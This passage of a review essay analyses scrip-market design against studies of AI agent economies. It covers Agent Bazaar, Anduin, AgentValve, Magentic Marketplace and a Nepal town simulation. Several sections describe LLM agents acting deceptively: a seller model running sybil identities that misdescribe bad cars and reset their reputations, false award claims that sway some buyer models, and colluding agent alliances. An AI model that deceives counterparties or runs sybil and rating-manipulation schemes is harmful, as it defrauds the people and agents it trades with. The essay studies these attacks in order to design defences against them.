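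Kash and colleagues expected free riding to keep colluding groups small. The agents in SCARCE had separate goals and still kept costly promises, which suggests that colluding groups of AI agents could grow larger than that. But many of their alliances collapsed into bidding wars in later rounds.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents barter three goods, then added traders who took goods and delivered nothing. A neutral mediator that carried out both sides of a trade kept the market going. The most damaging attack Ng and Shen devised reduced honest agents' utility by 13 percent. Scrip would not replace such a mediator, because a buyer who pays before delivery can be cheated in the same way.

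### One dishonest seller under many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which language models played 12 sellers and 12 buyers over 50 time steps. At each step a buyer saw up to five randomly chosen listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and could bid for one car or pass. After a purchase the buyer learned the car's true quality and could vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation was the share of upvotes among its last ten votes.

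One deceptive owner controlled 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 sellers. Each of its identities sold poor cars, worth $5,000 to a buyer, and described them as better ones in its own writing style. A buyer who paid $30,000 for such a car lost $25,000. When an identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the owner dropped it and opened another, which started at 0.8. This whitewashing worked, as it did on Kazaa, because every new account started with a good rating it hadn't earned.

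The deceptive owner took less than 5 percent of the market's revenue with three identities. With nine, it took 10 to 17 percent, depending on the buyers' model, and bids fell from about 10 per step to 6.

Buyers avoided most of the bad offers, even though the nine identities made up three quarters of the sellers. Each identity earned at most 1.7 percent of the market's revenue when the owner had three, and between 1.1 and 1.9 percent when it had nine. The owner's share therefore grew roughly in line with its number of identities, much as an owner's chance of getting a job does in the scrip model when it adds a few sybils.

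The fall in bids is harder to interpret. Karten and colleagues attribute it to buyers passing on suspicious listings, but they kept the number of sellers at 12, so each added sybil also replaced an honest seller. With nine sybils, only three honest sellers remained. If each seller had one listing, a buyer who saw five listings had a 16 percent chance of seeing no honest offer. In the scrip model, by contrast, sybils are added to the existing accounts without replacing any. Repeating the experiment with 12 honest sellers plus the sybils would separate the effect of buyers' suspicion from the effect of having fewer honest sellers.

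The evidence is also limited. Each setting had three runs, and all sellers used Gemini 3 Flash. The buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4, and the three companies that make these models have since released newer ones.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the sybils' fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use this gap systematically. When Karten and colleagues told Gemini buyers to check whether the price and reputation fitted the description, the revenue share of the deceptive owner with six identities fell by about 30 percent. They also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a careful buyer, which raised the share of sybil listings it detected from 88 to 92 percent.

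None of these defences would affect a scrip sybil. An extra account that does good work has a good reputation and an accurate description, so even a perfect fraud detector would not flag it.

### Ratings that follow real payments

In Agent Bazaar, every buyer saw the same reputation score for a given seller, whose owner could reset it by opening a new account. Ramji and colleagues designed a rating system, Anduin, that uses past payments to calculate separate scores for each buyer. They tested it on the x402 records mentioned earlier, which cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, from about 163,000 buyers to about 50,000 providers over 157 days between March and August 2026. All four authors did the work at Circle, which would benefit if such markets grew. Circle issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments.

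Suppose the small software company's agent has paid a code checker $4 and now wants to hire a translator for the first time. Another buyer has paid the same code checker and a translator $8 each. Anduin treats these payments as a route from the company to the translator, running through the code checker and the other buyer. A route can carry only as much trust as its smallest payment, here $4. A third buyer who has paid the code checker and the translator $1 each creates another route.

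Ramji and colleagues tried three ways of combining routes:

- The strictest rating lets all routes share the company's $4, so the translator scores 4.
- A looser rating lets each of the other buyers use the $4 separately, so the translator scores 4 + 1 = 5.
- The rating that performed best multiplies the $4 by the number of other buyers and lets them share the total, so the translator scores 8.

Suppose a dishonest translator invents 1,000 buyers and has each pay it $100. The money returns to the owner, who loses only the transaction fees. Under a rating that counted customers or sales, the translator would rank at the top. Under Anduin its score stays at zero, because none of the invented buyers has paid the code checker, so no route leads from the company to them. To create a route, they must pay the code checker, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that a dishonest provider's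 score cannot exceed what its owner has paid to outside providers, however many identities it uses. The proof assumes that the owner controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, and that no honest buyer has paid the dishonest provider.

They then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to push a new provider up the lists of 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 over 90 days. For comparison, they used collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers bought. The percentages are the attacker's cost as a share of the targeted buyers' spending.

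| Attacker's goal | Collaborative filtering | Anduin's best rating |
|---|---|---|
| First place with all 813 buyers | $358 (0.9%) | $8,259 (20%) |
| Top five with all 813 buyers | $138 (0.3%) | $1,661 (4%) |
| Top 25 with all 813 buyers | $50 (0.1%) | $554 (1.3%) |
| First place with the 79 largest buyers | $53 (0.1%) | $5,490 (15%) |
| First place with the largest buyer | $1.86 (0.01%) | $291 (2.3%) |

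Anduin makes manipulation much more expensive in every case, but the 20 percent figure applies only to an attacker who wants to rank first with everybody. An attacker could reach the top of the largest buyer's list for 2.3 percent of what that buyer had spent. If that buyer then moved a twentieth of its spending to the new provider, the attack would pay for itself within about the same period.

The extra protection barely reduces accuracy. With payments weighed as in the table, Anduin's best rating ranked the buyer's next choice of provider first for 22.8 percent of buyers, compared with 23.2 percent for collaborative filtering and 3.7 percent for a simple count of customers. This measures how well the ratings predict a choice, which need not be a good one. The 813 buyers are also unusual, because they were the only ones of about 137,000 in the 90-day period who returned within the next month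 and whose first new provider already had at least two customers.

An honest provider could still gain from a second name, though Ramji and colleagues do not consider this case. Suppose the buyer who paid the translator $8 instead pays $4 to each of the translator's two names. Under the strictest rating, each name scores 4, the same as the single name did before, and the translator now has two places on the company's list. Anduin's safeguard against invented customers does not apply to the owner in the scrip model, whose customers are real.

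The method may be more useful for credit limits. In an earlier example, an owner passed one unit of scrip back and forth between two accounts to make them look experienced and earn a higher limit. This trick would gain the owner nothing if the operator counted only jobs that linked an account to established members, as Anduin does with payments.

### Capping what buyers can lose

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published AgentValve, a payment system that limits buyers' losses instead of sellers' rankings. They built it because reviews of AI agents are easy to fake. They cite Xiong and colleagues' finding that one top-scoring review, costing between 0.25 and 6 cents, can lift a typical rated agent's score above 90 out of 100.

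AgentValve gives each trust relationship between two agents a capacity measured in money. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of these relationships connects them with enough unused capacity. The payment ties up capacity along the chain until the buyer reports on the service. A good report frees that capacity and adds a direct relationship between buyer and seller, with a capacity equal to the payment. A bad report destroys the tied-up capacity.

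Suppose honest agents have extended a fraudster only two credit lines of $10 each. Every payment to the fraudster must pass through one of these lines, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. Even if the fraudster creates thousands of identities that vouch for one another, they all share the same $20 limit.

Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 synthetic sybils to artificial networks and to networks based on Ethereum transactions. When buyers trusted an overall count of good reviews, 10,000 identities put 10,000 times as much money at risk as one identity did. Under AgentValve, the amount at risk did not change as identities were added. This follows directly from AgentValve's cap, so the test confirms that the design works as intended but does not measure how real owners would respond.

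The cap limits losses at any one moment, but not total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice bad work before the reporting deadline, AgentValve frees the capacity and the fraudster can use it again. A fraudster can also build up capacity by doing good work for a while. A new provider can get its first capacity by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to that capacity. This fee resembles the joining fee that would deter serial borrowers in a scrip market, because an owner who pays $5 for $5 of trust gains nothing by cheating once and leaving.

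Approving a common payment with AgentValve costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, while the median payment in the x402 records is one cent. AgentValve also rejects honest payments when the network is sparse. In the network based on real Ethereum transactions, 44 percent of sampled payments had no workable route, and the system accepted only half of all sampled payments even with generous limits on the length and number of routes. In the denser artificial networks, it accepted nearly all of them.

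Anduin and AgentValve both work without determining who owns which account. They tie an account's influence to money that has passed to outsiders, so creating more accounts does not create more influence. The corresponding step in a scrip market would be to stop an owner's selection weight from growing with its number of accounts. Neither system does this, because a sybil that works honestly earns its own good reports and real payments.

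### How AI buyers choose a seller

The scrip model assigns each job by a weighted random draw, whereas buyers of AI services usually choose for themselves. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied how AI buyers choose in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation from Microsoft. The buyer agents ordered meals from invented Mexican restaurants or hired invented contractors. Each searched a list, messaged some of the businesses, received offers and paid for one.

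One experiment tested whether the order of search results mattered by giving buyers three identical businesses in different positions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, which matches the scrip model's assumption that volunteers of equal weight are equally likely to be chosen. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors.

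The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Buyers accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some settings. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but their own results include a smaller one. GPT-4.1 accepted the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third's 13 percent, a ratio of 4.5, although the first offer was no better than the others.

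A market in which the fastest provider wins can still fit the scrip model. Suppose response times follow an exponential distribution, the usual description of waiting for a chance event. A provider's chance of answering first is then its average speed divided by the sum of all providers' speeds, which is the model's formula with speed as the selection weight. A provider that is on average twice as fast as a typical rival gets twice as many jobs.

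But an extra name would no longer help as much as an extra worker. If the software company registers its code checker under a second name, both accounts depend on the same program and answer at about the same time, so the second name rarely helps the company answer first. A copy on a separate server has its own response time, which gives the company another chance to be first. If one provider is always fastest, it gets every job it wants until it reaches its threshold, and slower providers get work only after that. These are inferences from the model, since Bansal and colleagues did not study sybils.

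Extra names could help an owner at an earlier stage, when buyers choose which businesses to contact. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. If a buyer contacts three of 12 listings at random, each with a different owner, each owner has a 25 percent chance of being contacted. An owner that adds two listings, making 14 in all, raises its chance to 55 percent.

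Buyers also chose worse when search lists were longer. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Sybils that lengthen the list might therefore harm requesters even if every one of them does good work. The scrip model doesn't have this problem, because its draw works equally well however many agents volunteer.

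Bansal and colleagues also tested false advertising, which, like sybils, can raise a business's selection weight. Some businesses claimed awards they had not won or customers they had never had. These claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-OSS-20b and a version of Qwen3-4B sent those businesses more orders.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the agents had no chance to learn from earlier purchases. Buyers that run on newer models may wait for a second offer. An operator could also remove the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a few seconds and showing them together in random order. This would bring the market closer to the draw that Kash and colleagues assume.

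### Do AI agents manage money like threshold players?

In the scrip model, an agent works only while its balance is below its threshold. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether AI agents would do this. The researchers placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and ran some of the 762 businesses, and the researchers recorded every rupee that changed hands.

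In nine runs, the researchers gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of what a typical agent owned. Thirteen simulated days later, the wealth gap between them and the other agents was still 96.7 percent of the grant. By two measures, the recipients spent only 3 or 4 percent of the money, while human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent.

This looks like hoarding, but threshold players might do the same. In the scrip model, a windfall doesn't make an agent want more services. If two identical agents have the same luck, except that one receives an extra unit of scrip, the gap between them closes only when the poorer one runs out and misses a purchase or the richer one reaches its threshold and turns down work. Otherwise, the richer agent stays one unit ahead, however many rounds they play.

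The experiment's results are therefore consistent both with agents that work until they reach a threshold well above their current balance and with agents that keep working however rich they are. The difference matters for a scrip market because a monetary crash is impossible if agents never stop working. A researcher could tell the two apart by giving some agents very large grants and counting the shifts they work afterwards, since agents with a threshold would stop working for a while.

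Agents in SCARCE handled their credits differently. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave one of the five agents 1,500 credits and the others 1,000. While the richer agent had more than two thirds of its budget left, it bid 472 credits on average and won first place in 45 percent of the rounds it entered. Once it had less than a third left, it bid 81 on average and won 11 percent. These agents could not earn more credits, so spending early left them less to bid later. They had no threshold to choose, but their behaviour suggests that AI agents do not always save.

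The choice of model may matter as much as the incentives. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b and changed nothing else, every outcome they measured changed, and median wealth fell by 23 percent. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though that comparison used only six pairs of runs. In the scrip model, two agents with the same costs, abilities and needs choose the same threshold. If thresholds also depend on which model an agent runs, an operator would have to infer them from agents' balances, as Kash and colleagues advise for other reasons. An update to a popular model could then change thousands of agents' thresholds on the same day.

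### Would flexible prices prevent a crash?

Kash and colleagues expect that flexible prices can prevent a crash, but this requires agents to change their prices. The town's business owners were free to do so, yet they changed the price of only about 0.3 percent of the 3,981 items on their menus, even though revenue was 4.6 times as high with many tourists as with few. Wages rose by 3 percent, which could be due to chance.

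Karten and colleagues found the opposite problem in a second experiment, in which five firms set a price every day for a simulated year. When each customer compared three firms, those running Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 87 percent of the Gemini firms and 67 percent of the GPT firms went bankrupt. Firms running Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept their prices above cost, and none failed. When the researchers let customers compare all five firms, most firms went bankrupt whichever model they ran, even when all of them had instructions never to sell at a loss.

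Firms in Agent Bazaar had to set a price each day, while owners in the town simulation changed a price only if they thought to do so. An operator who relied on flexible prices to absorb extra scrip could therefore find that prices don't change, as happened in the town, and trade would then stop just as it does when the price is fixed.
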